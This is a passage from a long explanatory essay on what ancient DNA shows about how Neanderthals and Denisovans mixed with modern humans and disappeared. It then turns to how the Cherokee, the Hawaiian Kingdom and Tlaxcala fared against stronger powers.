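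Both can be right, because numbers can crash long before the genome shows it. A population with 500 breeding members loses only about a thousandth of its diversity each generation, or some 8 per cent over the 2,500 years of the decline. The Goyet woman probably lived near its start, so her DNA can't show what happened afterwards. Mitochondrial DNA follows only the maternal line, and Fotiadou and colleagues say that only more full genomes can show how complete the earlier turnover was. Mitochondrial DNA also can't show why the population fell, because the graph would look much the same whether Neanderthal women died childless or left to live with modern humans.

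### Mixed groups that died out too

The clearest direct evidence of absorption comes from the four modern humans with recent Neanderthal ancestors, who lived at the caves of Peștera cu Oase in Romania and Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria. At least a few Neanderthals in south-eastern Europe therefore had descendants who grew up among modern humans. An ancestor four generations back, a great-great-grandparent, contributes about 6 per cent of a person's DNA on average.

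Bossoms Mesa and colleagues place those descendants, who were early Europeans, among groups that contributed little to any living population. The Neanderthal DNA in living people comes mainly from other mixing, probably with other groups. *Our Tangled Family Tree* (2021) describes a man from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia who had about as much Neanderthal ancestry as people in Europe and Asia have today, but in longer stretches. The length of those stretches dates the mixing to between 58,000 and 52,000 years ago.

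A weaker population that joins a larger one therefore also takes on the larger one's risks. Modern humans eventually replaced Neanderthals in Europe, but the modern human groups at Oase and Bacho Kiro, with whom some Neanderthals had children, did not last there.

Neanderthal populations also replaced each other. Massilani and colleagues report that Neanderthals related to western groups replaced an older population in the Altai Mountains sometime between about 110,000 and 70,000 years ago, with no detectable mixing. The older population may have died out before the newcomers arrived. Small groups could evidently disappear without modern humans being involved.

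### Denisovans and their descendants in Oceania

Geneticists know the Denisovans from only a handful of bones and teeth, but the remains show that they often mixed with Neanderthals. One bone from Denisova Cave came from a child with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father. Massilani and colleagues also found Denisovan DNA in two Neanderthals who lived there between about 120,000 and 110,000 years ago. Both belonged to the older Altai population that western Neanderthals later replaced.

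Until recently, the only high-quality Denisovan genome came from a woman who lived about 65,000 years ago. *A high-coverage genome from a 200,000-year-old Denisovan* (2025) adds a second, from a man's molar found in Denisova Cave. He belonged to a small group that had mixed with early Neanderthals. Other Denisovans, who had mixed with later Neanderthals, then replaced that group. Both replacements in the Altai removed a population that had mixed with its neighbours, so mixing was not enough to save either.

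Modern humans met several Denisovan populations. The Max Planck Society's *Multiple Denisovan-related ancestries in Papuans* describes a study of 161 genomes from Island Southeast Asia and New Guinea, which found that Papuans carry DNA from two Denisovan lineages. Those lineages had been separate for about 350,000 years, longer than modern humans have existed by most estimates.

Papuans have some of the highest levels of Denisovan ancestry. *Introgressed mitochondrial fragments from archaic hominins alter nuclear genome function* (2026) puts the share at up to about 5 per cent and dates the mixing to between 54,000 and 44,000 years ago. A model in *Resolving out of Africa event for Papua New Guinean population* (2025) puts the share at 3.2 per cent and dates the mixing to only about 31,000 years ago. The dates may differ so much because the model allows for one episode of mixing, when there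 were at least two.

Denisovan ancestry lasted better in some places than in others. The Max Planck Society's *Some early East Asians did not meet Denisovans* reports that a man who lived near Tianyuan in China about 40,000 years ago had slightly more than 0.2 per cent, the highest level the researchers found among ancient and living people in mainland Eurasia. People with less Denisovan ancestry, or none, later moved in and diluted it. In New Guinea and the islands nearby, isolation probably helped to keep the share high. Reilly, Rong and colleagues (2026) examine how isolation and interbreeding with archaic humans affected people in this region in *Long-term isolation and archaic introgression shape functional genetic variation in Near Oceania*. They sequenced the genomes of 177 people from 12 populations, according to AlphaGalileo's *Genomes from Oceania offer new clues to human evolution*.

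Nobody knows how the Denisovans disappeared. DNA and bones show that they lived in Denisova Cave until about 60,000 years ago, and the Denisovan ancestry of Papuans shows that some must have survived elsewhere for thousands of years longer. Without a genome from one of these later Denisovans, researchers can't check whether modern humans had been joining their groups.

### Mostly displacement, with some absorption

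The share of Neanderthal DNA in living people doesn't show how the Neanderthals disappeared. If modern humans had outnumbered them fifty to one and absorbed every one of them, the mixed population would have had about 2 per cent Neanderthal ancestry. But a small founding group of modern humans that mixed a little with Neanderthals and then grew rapidly would have the same share, even if nearly all other Neanderthals died without descendants.

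The geographic distribution of Neanderthal DNA is more informative. *Our Tangled Family Tree* reports that East Asians have 8 to 20 per cent more of it than Europeans, or roughly 2.2 per cent of the genome compared with 2 per cent. Europeans should have the most if modern humans absorbed large numbers of Neanderthals as they spread across Europe, which was a Neanderthal heartland. This evidence is not decisive, because later migrants with less Neanderthal ancestry may have lowered the European figure. But it fits the lack of recent mixing in the last north-western Neanderthals and the failure of the mixed groups at Oase and Bacho Kiro.

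*Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* (2016) calls the overall pattern "leaky replacement", and newer evidence still supports that description. Modern humans displaced most Neanderthals and absorbed a few, who now have billions of descendants. Akey's claim that Neanderthals were "largely absorbed" is stronger than the DNA evidence supports, although a sample of late Neanderthals from western Asia could prove him right. Bones and genes can't show whether the few who joined modern human groups had any say in those groups.

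Nobody has found a separate Neanderthal population that lasted longer because it mixed with modern humans. Early mixing might have helped by adding genetic diversity to a small population, and Neanderthals survived for well over 100,000 years after it first happened. But Neanderthals from both Croatia and Siberia carry DNA from that early mixing, so there may be no unmixed population to compare them with. Groups from the final period can in principle be compared. If recent mixing had helped Neanderthals survive, the longest-surviving groups should show signs of it, but the Neanderthals of Belgium and France, among the last in their region, had no detectable recent modern human ancestry.

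## What is kept after mixing: genes, male lines and languages

Some Neanderthal variants are common in living people, while long stretches of our chromosomes have no Neanderthal DNA. Most of this sorting happened soon after the mixing, and it depended on how each variant affected its carriers in their new population.

### Why harmful variants disappeared quickly

Natural selection works poorly in small populations, where luck in having children outweighs slight genetic differences. As a rough rule, selection has little effect on a variant that reduces its carriers' average number of children by a fraction smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding individuals. For example, a variant that reduces it by 1/5,000 spreads or vanishes almost at random among 1,000 breeders, where the threshold is 1/2,000. Among 10,000 breeders the threshold is 1/20,000, and selection gradually removes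 the variant. A population that stays small for a very long time therefore accumulates many slightly harmful variants.

Harris and Nielsen (2016), in *The Genetic Cost of Neanderthal Introgression*, combined published figures for Neanderthal inbreeding with data on how harmful new mutations usually are, and inferred that Neanderthals had at least 40 per cent lower fitness than modern humans. This means that someone with a Neanderthal genome, competing with modern humans for the same places, would on average have left at least 40 per cent fewer children. Neanderthals could still sustain their population among themselves, as they had for several hundred thousand years. A child with one Neanderthal parent and one modern human parent would have had roughly half the handicap.

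Early mixed descendants inherited these variants in long blocks, so those with more Neanderthal DNA had noticeably fewer children and the Neanderthal share fell fast. Within a few generations, further mixing had spread the remaining Neanderthal DNA thinly and left everyone with a similar amount, so selection had little to act on. *Limits of long-term selection against Neandertal introgression* (Petr, Pääbo and colleagues, 2019) simulated a population that began with 10 per cent Neanderthal ancestry. The share dropped abruptly in about the first ten generations and then hardly changed for 45,000 years.

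Some researchers had expected a much slower decline. Harris and Nielsen (2017), in *Q&A*, cited a study of 51 ancient people in which those who lived earlier had more Neanderthal ancestry than those who lived later. Petr and colleagues traced that trend to a faulty assumption about migration between Africa and western Eurasia. When they measured Neanderthal ancestry directly, using a second high-quality Neanderthal genome, the trend was close to flat, although they could not exclude a fall of about half a percentage point. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, also found, from more than 300 ancient and modern genomes, that most selection for and against Neanderthal variants happened within about 100 generations of mixing.

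Geneticists call the largest gaps "deserts". *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity* finds eight deserts, on chromosomes 3, 7 and 8, that appear in all five maps it compares. One contains part of a gene involved in brain development and language, but the study detected no common function among the genes in another 36 probable deserts. Popular Archaeology's *A new timeline for Neanderthal interbreeding with modern humans* reports that the deserts already existed in people who lived more than 40,000 years ago, so some of the missing Neanderthal variants may have been lethal to children of mixed ancestry.

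Harris and Nielsen inferred from the early drop that the two populations may have merged, if Neanderthal ancestry started at about 10 per cent and modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals ten to one. This is weak evidence for absorption, because the starting figure depends on the assumed burden of harmful variants. Their 2016 paper shows that if many of these variants do damage only in people with two copies, the Neanderthal share could have risen after the mixing instead of falling.

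Quanta Magazine's *The Downside to Neanderthal DNA* (2016) suggests that mixing with modern humans probably slowed the Neanderthals' decline through genetic rescue. Conservation biologists use this method when they bring outsiders into an inbred population to improve its health. If mixing had this effect, selection should have kept modern human variants most often in the functional parts of the Neanderthal genome, but Reich points out that those parts have less modern human DNA than the rest. Selection apparently removed many functional Neanderthal variants from modern humans and many functional modern human variants from Neanderthals, perhaps because in each population the minority's genes worked less well with the majority's.

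### A Denisovan gene in Tibet

A useful gene variant can spread even if very few people carry it at first. The best-documented example is a Denisovan version of *EPAS1*, a gene that helps control the body's response to low oxygen. When lowlanders move to high altitude, their bodies make more red blood cells. The extra cells carry more oxygen but thicken the blood, which can strain the heart and endanger pregnancies. The Denisovan version weakens this response. *On the Distribution of Tract Lengths During Adaptive Introgression* gives its frequency among Tibetans as 85 per cent.

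Geneticists identified its origin by sequencing the region around the gene in 40 Tibetans and 40 Han Chinese. The Tibetan version came with a highly unusual set of neighbouring variants, which only mixing with Denisovans or their close relatives could convincingly explain.

Apart from *EPAS1*, Tibetans have little Denisovan DNA. *Introgressive Hybridization and Hypoxia Adaptation in High-Altitude Vertebrates* reports that it makes up between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of their genomes, about the same as in lowland East Asians. It also reports that *EPAS1* is the only Denisovan-derived region in Tibetans with statistical evidence that selection favoured it. A Denisovan variant with no effect on survival or reproduction would typically be about 200 times rarer than the *EPAS1* variant is in Tibetans.

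The variant entered the shared ancestors of Tibetans and Han Chinese perhaps 43,000 years ago. Selection for it began much later, around 12,000 years ago by one estimate, with a plausible range of about 2,000 to 50,000 years ago. *Human genetic history on the Tibetan Plateau in the past 5100 years* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traces the variant in the DNA of 89 people who had lived on the plateau. A person who lived 5,100 years ago already carried it, and it became much more common over the past 2,800 years. Even a modest benefit can make a variant common if it lasts long enough. If each copy is 2 per cent more likely than the alternative to reach the next generation, a variant goes from 1 per cent to 85 per cent in about 320 generations, or 8,000 years.

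If these dates are roughly right, the variant survived for some 30,000 years by luck, then spread because people had settled in a place where it helped them. Denisovans were living on the plateau by 160,000 years ago, but the early Tibetans in Wang and colleagues' data did not have unusual amounts of archaic DNA, so their ancestors probably brought the variant from the lowlands. The Denisovans had almost certainly been extinct for thousands of years by the time the variant became common.

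### What X chromosomes suggest about who mated with whom

Living people have especially little Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome. In *Integrating sex-bias into studies of archaic introgression on chromosome X*, Chevy, Huerta-Sánchez and Ramachandran (2023) reviewed published estimates and found that the Neanderthal share on the other chromosomes was typically about five times as high.

Platt, Harris and Tishkoff (2026), in *Interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans was strongly sex biased*, looked for an explanation in the modern human DNA that entered Neanderthals roughly 250,000 years ago. They used three Neanderthal genomes, which The Pennsylvania Gazette dates to about 122,000, 80,000 and 52,000 years ago. The share of modern human ancestry was 62 per cent higher on the Neanderthals' X chromosomes than on their other chromosomes. The team concluded that most of the couples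 paired a Neanderthal man with a modern human woman.

Platt and Tishkoff (2026), in *Cultural and social drivers of human genetic variation*, give two reasons for rejecting selection as the cause. If Neanderthal and modern human genes on the X chromosome had worked badly together, modern human DNA should be scarce on Neanderthal X chromosomes too, but it is plentiful. If Neanderthal X chromosomes had instead been full of harmful mutations, selection should have favoured the modern human versions, above all in genes and the DNA that controls them, but the excess modern human DNA is mostly in the stretches between genes.

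The alternative depends on how people inherit the X chromosome. Women have two and men have one, so in a population with equal numbers of each, women carry two-thirds of the X chromosomes but half of the non-sex chromosomes. If every modern human who joined the Neanderthals had been a woman, the modern human share of ancestry on the X chromosome would have been 4/3 of the share on the non-sex chromosomes, or 33 per cent more. If every Neanderthal who joined modern humans had been a man, the Neanderthal share on the X chromosome would have been 2/3 of the share on the non-sex chromosomes.

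Both observed differences are much larger than that, so a single episode of mixing could not have produced them through sex bias alone, even if the bias had been total. Platt told Roth (2026), in *Were Neanderthal men the Romeos of the prehistoric world?*, that the team "almost couldn't turn the bias up high enough" in its models. The bias would have to continue among the mixed descendants, with men of more Neanderthal ancestry pairing with women of more modern human ancestry. On most chromosomes, the advantage to modern human DNA in women and to Neanderthal DNA in men would roughly cancel out. But X chromosomes are carried by women two-thirds of the time, so modern human versions would become slightly more common in every generation.

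Migration is a rival explanation. In a Neanderthal group at El Sidrón in Spain, the men were close relatives but the women apparently were not, which suggests that women moved to their partners' groups. Archaeologist Juan Manuel Jiménez Arenas thinks modern human women may have joined Neanderthal bands in the same way, according to a Science Media Centre Spain article. Platt, Harris and Tishkoff consider mate preference a simpler explanation than migration alone, but Tishkoff told The Pennsylvania Gazette that they can't rule out migration by women.

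Selection may also have reduced Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome. The anthropologist Hawks notes in *Matrilineal networks may be the key to understanding Neanderthal mixture* that some modern human variants on the X chromosome spread rapidly as people moved into Eurasia, which could have removed much of the Neanderthal DNA from that chromosome. In Chevy and colleagues' simulations, selection against harmful variants reduced archaic DNA on the X chromosome well below the level that sex bias alone would produce.

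Reich doubts the measurement. He calls the excess of modern human ancestry on Neanderthal X chromosomes "not compelling", because four other chromosomes have even higher estimates. The methods also miss a lot of this ancestry, and may miss a different amount on the X chromosome than on other chromosomes.

A bias towards Neanderthal fathers is plausible, but three genomes can't establish that anyone's preferences caused it or show which side had more power. Marriages between allied bands and the abduction of women could leave the same genetic pattern.

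### How Neanderthals lost their own Y chromosomes and mitochondrial DNA

The Y chromosome follows a single line of ancestors from father to son because it isn't reshuffled the way most DNA is. Mitochondrial DNA does the same on the mother's side. A man's male line ends if he has no sons, even if he has daughters.

Neanderthals lost their original mitochondrial and Y-chromosome lines. Their early relatives at Sima de los Huesos in Spain, who lived between 430,000 and 300,000 years ago, had mitochondrial DNA resembling that of Denisovans. Later Neanderthals had mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes closer to those of modern humans. According to Reich, the main populations of Neanderthals and modern humans separated between 825,000 and 694,000 years ago, but their mitochondrial lines separated only 495,000 to 387,000 years ago and their Y lines 433,000 to 346,000 years ago. The later Neanderthals'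 mitochondrial and Y lines must therefore have entered the population through later mixing.

That mixing supplied only about 5 per cent of the rest of the Neanderthal genome. A line that starts at 5 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of taking over by luck, so the chance of both doing so is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Akst, in *Y Chromosome from Early Modern Humans Replaced Neanderthal Y*, reports a 2020 study in *Science* suggesting that the modern human Y chromosome gave its carriers an advantage. That could be because the original Neanderthal Y had built up harmful mutations. Such an advantage would be an exception, since Neanderthals tended to lose working modern human DNA.

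Reich's idea that expanding newcomers created the Neanderthals offers a different explanation. If the newcomers inherited group membership from their fathers and took in local women, their Y chromosomes would have survived while the rest of their DNA became mostly local. But in almost all of his simulations, mitochondrial DNA also becomes local unless the newcomers' version has an advantage of at least about 5 per cent. His simulations of harmful mutations suggest that they probably build up too slowly to create so large a difference. A version in which membership passed from mothers fits Platt, Harris and Tishkoff's result better, but the survival of the newcomers' Y chromosomes then needs another explanation. Reich suggests that women may have preferred men whose fathers came from the newcomers.

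Late Neanderthals still had a mostly Neanderthal genome, but a geneticist who had only their Y chromosomes and mitochondrial DNA might conclude that modern humans had replaced the Neanderthals more than 200,000 years ago.

### Farmers, foragers and steppe migrants in Europe

Farmers from western Anatolia and the Aegean began to spread through Europe about 8,500 years ago. The people already there were foragers, who hunted and gathered their food. Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, describe how the farmers mixed more and more with foragers as they advanced. In many regions forager ancestry was scarce in the first farming villages, then rose over the next two or three thousand years. But the foragers' descendants became farmers, and foraging disappeared as the main way of life in most of Europe.

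Some Neanderthal DNA also survived this second absorption. Tsoupas and colleagues compared 102 ancient foragers with 613 early farmers, and found that Neanderthal DNA averaged 2.42 per cent in the foragers and 2.08 per cent in the farmers. In both groups the share rises from south-east to north-west. In the simulations, the first modern humans to settle Europe created this gradient, and the farmers acquired it by mixing with those first settlers' descendants.

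About 5,000 years ago, herders from the steppe grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas began to move into Europe. Hawks notes that the male lines of some resident populations then almost disappeared, while their maternal lines changed much less. In Iberia, an extreme example, the geneticist Iñigo Olalde and colleagues estimated in 2019 that people with steppe ancestry had replaced about 40 per cent of the region's ancestry by 2000 BC, but nearly all of its Y chromosomes. Olalde and colleagues estimated in 2018 that newcomers replaced about 90 per cent of Britain's ancestry within a few centuries, and later work suggests the figure may be even higher.

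The two figures for Iberia are compatible because a Y chromosome comes from only one of a person's many ancestors. Suppose newcomer men father all the children in a village and all the mothers are local. Every boy has a newcomer's Y chromosome, but only half of the children's ancestry comes from the newcomers. If those boys later have children with women from unmixed villages nearby, the newcomers' share falls to a quarter, but every boy still has a newcomer's Y chromosome.

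DNA can't show why the local male lines ended. The newcomers may have killed or driven off local men. It's also possible that a few families passed herds and status from father to son, and that their sons had slightly more surviving sons for twenty generations.

### Surviving traits are not evidence of influence

The earlier inhabitants contributed about 60 per cent of later ancestry in Iberia and 10 per cent or less in Britain. This difference does not establish that they had more bargaining power in Iberia, because a 60 per cent share could follow either a partnership between equals or a conquest in which the victors took local wives.

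The genetic cases have the same limitation. Harmful Neanderthal variants disappeared because their carriers had fewer children, and the Denisovan *EPAS1* variant spread because it helped people at high altitude. Tsoupas and colleagues think most of the remaining Neanderthal DNA has made no difference to survival. A trait tends to last if it helps the mixed population or does it little harm, whether or not the people it came from ever had the power to get what they wanted.

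We can sometimes learn more from the loss of a trait. When nearly all of a region's male lines end within a few centuries, local men probably lost land, marriages or their lives. The DNA still shows only that they did badly, not whether they had any say in what happened.

### Is Basque an exception?

Several hundred thousand people around the western Pyrenees, in Spain and France, speak Basque, a language with no known living relatives. Most linguists think people in the region spoke an ancestor of Basque before the arrival of Indo-European languages, the family that includes Spanish, French and English. Indo-European languages probably reached western Europe with people of steppe ancestry.

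The Basques have substantial steppe ancestry, and most Basque men have Y chromosomes from the newcomers' lines. Olalde and colleagues found that Basques today genetically resemble the people of Iron Age Iberia, who were already mixed, and have little of the ancestry that later arrived from elsewhere in the Mediterranean. If the linguists are right about the age of the Basque language, it survived both a large change in ancestry and the replacement of most male lines.

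The survival of Basque is harder to explain than the spread of *EPAS1*. Basque has no built-in advantage over other languages, and is useful mainly because other people nearby speak it. Saying that it survived because it served the mixed population explains little, since we could say the same of any language that survived. For a gene, geneticists can at least compare its frequency with what chance would produce.

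Children may have learned the language from local mothers and their relatives. Hawks describes something similar among the ancestors of the Polynesians. Their maternal lines were mostly Asian, and many of their Y chromosomes came from Melanesian men who had joined them, but they spoke the Austronesian languages of the mothers' side. If this also happened in the Pyrenees, the newcomers' sons grew up speaking the local language because local people were so numerous or played such a large part in raising them.

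That might count as influence, but only if the newcomers wanted their children to speak a different language. Nobody wrote down what either side wanted, and a few men who married into local villages may have been happy to learn the local language.

A language that survived the Bronze Age could still die out later. People on Iberia's Mediterranean coast also had steppe ancestry and kept a non-Indo-European language, now called Iberian, but it died out under Roman rule. Basque survived, perhaps because its speakers lived in and around mountains where Latin spread less completely.

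Basque is still a stronger case of survival than any of the genes. *EPAS1* could spread after the Denisovans were gone, but a spoken language lasts only if a community keeps teaching it to children. The Basques therefore survived as a distinct group as well as through their descendants. We can judge whether that group could refuse its more powerful neighbours anything only by looking at particular disputes, and the written evidence for those comes from much later.

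## Peoples who adopted the stronger side's ways or fought as its allies

Historians can learn from court rulings, land registers and petitions what a weaker people wanted and whether they got it. Three peoples left unusually full records of this kind. The Cherokee of the south-eastern United States and the Hawaiian Kingdom rebuilt their institutions on the model of the powers that threatened them. Tlaxcala, an independent state in central Mexico, fought beside the Spanish. All three peoples still have descendants and a name, but they differed greatly in how long they could refuse what the stronger side wanted.

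### The Cherokee and a ruling that nobody enforced

In the early nineteenth century the Cherokee held land in Georgia, North Carolina, Alabama and Tennessee. Sequoyah, a Cherokee, invented a script for their language. The Cherokee built a capital at New Echota, passed written laws and adopted a constitution in 1827. Many lived by farming, and the richest ran plantations with enslaved workers. An 1835 census counted 16,542 Cherokee in the four states and 1,592 slaves. Their newspaper, the Cherokee Phoenix, printed tables of people, slaves and property by district as a rough guide to "the progress of civilization". According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, the constitution was also a way to tell Americans that the Cherokee were a sovereign nation and could not be removed without their consent.

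The Cherokee already had treaties with the United States, which had made peace with them after they sided with Britain in the American Revolution and had promised to protect their boundaries. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *The Cherokee Nation Cases (1831-1832)* reports that the United States kept this promise for several decades, though it also continued to acquire Cherokee land by treaty. A list of Cherokee land cessions on TNGenWeb, a Tennessee genealogy site, shows at least nine tracts acquired in a single treaty in 1819, then no more cessions until 1835. *The Cherokee Nation of Indians*, an official history, records that federal negotiators asked for more land in the 1820s and failed to get it. The sixteen years without a cession are the best evidence that the Cherokee had influence, since the United States plainly wanted the land.

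Georgia responded to the constitution by declaring the Cherokee government abolished and setting up a process to give Cherokee land to white citizens. The Cherokee had no vote in Georgia or in Congress, where southern representatives pushed through the Indian Removal Act of 1830. The act authorised President Andrew Jackson to negotiate treaties under which Native nations would move west of the Mississippi.

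The Cherokee hired a former attorney general, William Wirt, and sued Georgia. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Supreme Court found that it could not hear the case, because the Cherokee were neither a state of the union nor a foreign country. They soon had a case it could hear. Georgia had made it a crime for white people to live in Cherokee territory without a state licence, and had imprisoned two missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, for breaking that law. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Court struck the law down. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a weak state could accept a stronger one's protection without giving up its right to govern itself, and that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

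The victory did not last, partly because the Court could not enforce it. It sent its order to a Georgia court, which ignored it, and gave no instructions to federal marshals, so Jackson had no order to carry out. Jackson wrote to a general that the decision "has fell still born". Georgia also had its own armed guard. Turtle Talk's *Justice Breyer on the Cherokee Cases* (2010), a post on a Native American law blog, attributes Georgia's success to that force and to a Congress and a president who let the state use it.

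The case was also about the freedom of two white missionaries, which Georgia could grant without giving up any land. In late 1832, South Carolina declared a federal tariff void within its borders. Jackson treated this as an attack on the union, which made it awkward for him to tolerate similar defiance from Georgia. In a lecture reproduced in Turtle Talk's *Justice Breyer and “The Yale Lectures”*, the Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer says newspapers began to ask how the two states' defiance differed. Georgia's governor pardoned the missionaries, who left prison in January 1833 and gave up their case. This resolved Jackson's problem without making the Cherokee any safer.

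He still wanted a treaty, and a small Cherokee faction signed one at New Echota in December 1835. Neither John Ross, the principal chief, nor any other officer of the nation took part. At most about 500 of the nation's roughly 17,000 people attended. The signers included Elias Boudinot, a former editor of the *Phoenix*. Under the treaty, the Cherokee gave up all their remaining land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and a share in about 7.8 million acres farther west, most of which already belonged to Cherokee who had moved there.

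The army began rounding people up in May 1838, and the last survivors reached the west in March 1839. Butler, a doctor and missionary, went with them. Nobody kept a full count of the deaths. The National Park Service's *What Happened on the Trail of Tears* gives Butler's estimate that more than 4,000 people died, nearly a fifth of the Cherokee. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Trails of Tears, Plural* puts the deaths at around 2,000 in detention camps and another 2,000 to 3,000 on the journey and shortly after it.

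The Cherokee government survived the loss of its land. In August 1839, Ross became principal chief of a reconstituted nation with its capital at Tahlequah, in what is now Oklahoma, where the nation still has its headquarters. About 1,000 people who had escaped the round-up formed what is now the Eastern Band, based in North Carolina. In the second half of the twentieth century, the Supreme Court revived Marshall's reasoning, and the Worcester decision became Native nations' strongest legal precedent to use against state and local governments.

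The United States signed the early treaties when it was a new country and wanted peace with armed neighbours who had recently fought for Britain. By the 1820s, settlers far outnumbered the Cherokee, and no foreign power was likely to help them. Their new institutions made their claim more persuasive to judges, missionaries and northern sympathisers, but gave neither Georgia nor Jackson a reason to let them stay. This case is a problem for any argument, including Assadi's, that shared property law protects the weaker side, because the Cherokee lost their land even though the Supreme Court had upheld their title to it.

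### Hawaii's land law and the settlers' votes

Unlike the Cherokee, the Hawaiian Kingdom had a government that foreign powers treated as sovereign. In 1840 it adopted a constitution with a king, a house of nobles and an elected house, and it later made treaties with Britain, France and the United States. By 1851 it employed 48 foreigners as officials. King Kamehameha III explained that he could easily manage his own subjects but needed foreigners to deal with other foreigners.

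The kingdom also rewrote its land law. Banner (2005), in *Preparing to Be Colonized*, explains this as preparation for conquest. Under the old system, commoners held land from the chiefs, and everyone held it ultimately from the king, who could take it back. Nobody could sell land, and the government used this rule to turn away foreigners who wanted to buy. But Britain took New Zealand in 1840 and France took Tahiti in 1842. In 1843, the commander of a single British warship annexed Hawaii and ruled it for five months before handing it back on orders from London.

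The Hawaiian king's legal advisers knew that when the United States acquired territory, it usually respected private titles but gave much weaker protection to land that indigenous people held by custom. Banner argues that the Hawaiian elite therefore adopted private ownership in advance as "a kind of vaccine", expecting to lose their country but hoping to keep their estates. In 1847 the king asked his council whether a foreign power would respect his lands if he had them written in a book. He then suggested listing them in the same book as everyone else's, so that nobody could mistake them for government property.

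The kingdom carried out this division, known as the Māhele, between 1845 and 1855. The chiefs received 1.6 million acres, the government 1.5 million and the king nearly 1 million. Commoners, who made up most of the population, received 29,000 acres, less than 1 per cent of the total. Many missed the deadline for claims, others preferred the old system, and some chiefs threatened tenants who wanted to file.

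Commoners also saw the danger in letting foreigners buy land. Petitioners from Maui warned that foreigners would arrive "with cash ready to purchase land" and that Hawaiians, who had no cash, would dwindle away. When the legislature considered the change in 1850, the nobles supported it unanimously. The elected house opposed it at first, but it became law.

The plan worked for many of the chiefs' families. When the United States annexed Hawaii, it recognised the titles from the Māhele, and in the 1930s some native Hawaiians still owned tens of thousands of acres. Banner thinks that without the Māhele the federal government would have claimed all the land in the islands. By the time of annexation, however, Hawaiian owners who had plenty of land but little cash had sold much of the land the law was supposed to protect.

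Accounts differ on when Hawaiians lost their land. In 1866, Mark Twain reported that Americans owned the great sugar plantations. Stauffer, in *Kahana*, studied commoners' homesteads in one part of Oʻahu and found that large-scale losses began only after an 1874 law on mortgages and foreclosure. Both may be right, if chiefs and the government sold large tracts early and commoners lost their small plots later. Judges also changed who inherited. Argueta Funes (2024) shows that they interpreted the kingdom's adoption and inheritance laws with the stated aim of civilising Hawaiians.

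Hawaii's royal family lost its land through a measure that was probably meant to protect it. In 1864 Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled that the king's private estate could pass only to the next monarch. The legislature then barred monarchs from selling the estate, which prevented an extravagant king from wasting it but made it look like public property. The United States seized the estate when it annexed Hawaii. Queen Liliʻuokalani sued, and in 1910 an American court ruled that the land had belonged to the office of the monarch and not to her.

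Land sales had created a class of wealthy American landowners, and a new constitution in 1887 increased their voting power. The University of Hawaii at Manoa's *July 6, 1887* quotes the historian Jon Osorio's account of how a small committee of white residents forced King Kalākaua to sign it. Monarchs had appointed the nobles for life, but now they would be elected by voters who had property worth $3,000 or an income of $600 a year. The constitution gave the vote to literate men of Hawaiian, American or European descent and excluded Chinese and Japanese residents, who by 1890 were just over half of the men of voting age.

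Figures from Schmitt, in *Voter Participation Rates in Hawaii Before 1900*, show the effect on the electorate in 1887–88.

| Group | Share of population | Share of voters for the lower house | Share of voters for the upper house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native and part-Hawaiian | 49.7% | 64.0% | 35.5% |
| American | 2.3% | 5.5% | 22.0% |
| British | 1.5% | 4.6% | 18.4% |
| German | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
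| Portuguese | 10.5% | 19.3% | 4.8% |

Americans, Britons and Germans were about 5 per cent of the population but 49 per cent of the voters for the upper house. Roughly 9,300 Hawaiians could vote for the lower house, but only about 1,100 for the upper.

Even this did not give the settlers' party secure control. In 1890 some white workers in Honolulu voted with its opponents, and the new legislature removed the cabinet that had taken office with the 1887 constitution. In January 1893, after Liliʻuokalani tried to introduce her own constitution, a settler-led group deposed her while American marines were ashore. The new regime required anyone voting for its constitutional convention to swear allegiance to it. Voter registration for the lower house fell from 14,113 in 1890 to 2,693 in 1897, the year before annexation, according to Schmitt's figures.

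By 1900, under American rule, voter registration had recovered to 11,216. Hawaiians again had enough votes to win elections, but the US president appointed the governor, who could veto their laws.

### Tlaxcala's three centuries of petitions

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with 450 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*. The Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs, fought him and then joined him. They supplied thousands of warriors and gave the Spanish a place to retreat to when the Aztecs drove them out of their capital. The capital fell in 1521, after which Spain no longer needed help against the Aztecs.

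Tlaxcala found other ways to be useful to the Spanish. Its men fought in later Spanish campaigns in Guatemala and western Mexico, and its leaders adopted Christianity early. In 1591 it agreed to send 400 families to settle the dangerous northern frontier. It was also useful to the crown, which was trying to rein in its conquistadors, because they could not control a loyal city directly under the king.

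In return, Tlaxcala kept a council of its own nobles. One delegation travelled to Spain in the late 1520s, and another in 1535 won the title of "very loyal" city and a guarantee that the king would not hand Tlaxcala over to a private lord. Under Spanish law, subjects who had served the king could compile sworn testimony about their services and request rewards. Tlaxcala presented itself as a conqueror that deserved the same treatment as Cortés's men.

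It kept doing so for centuries. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a document, produced between 1732 and 1808, that sets out privileges sixteenth-century monarchs had granted. *Indian Lords, Hispanic Gentlemen* describes how José Salazar hired a scribe about 250 years after the conquest to search the city's register of nobles. The scribe confirmed that Salazar descended from a Tlaxcalan leader of Cortés's time and that later generations of the family had served on the council.

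The petitions also suggest that the privileges were insecure. The council spent almost two centuries on one legal effort to free the city from tribute, which it would hardly have needed if the crown had reliably granted the exemption. Epidemics killed much of the population, Spanish estates spread, and a Spanish governor had authority over the council. The nobles gained most from the privileges that remained. They used the city's record of service to justify their control of the council and their right to tribute and labour from commoners. Mexican independence in 1821 removed the king to whom Tlaxcalans had always appealed, and the new republic did not allow separate Indian governments. Tlaxcala did keep its territory separate from its neighbours', and became a Mexican state in 1857.

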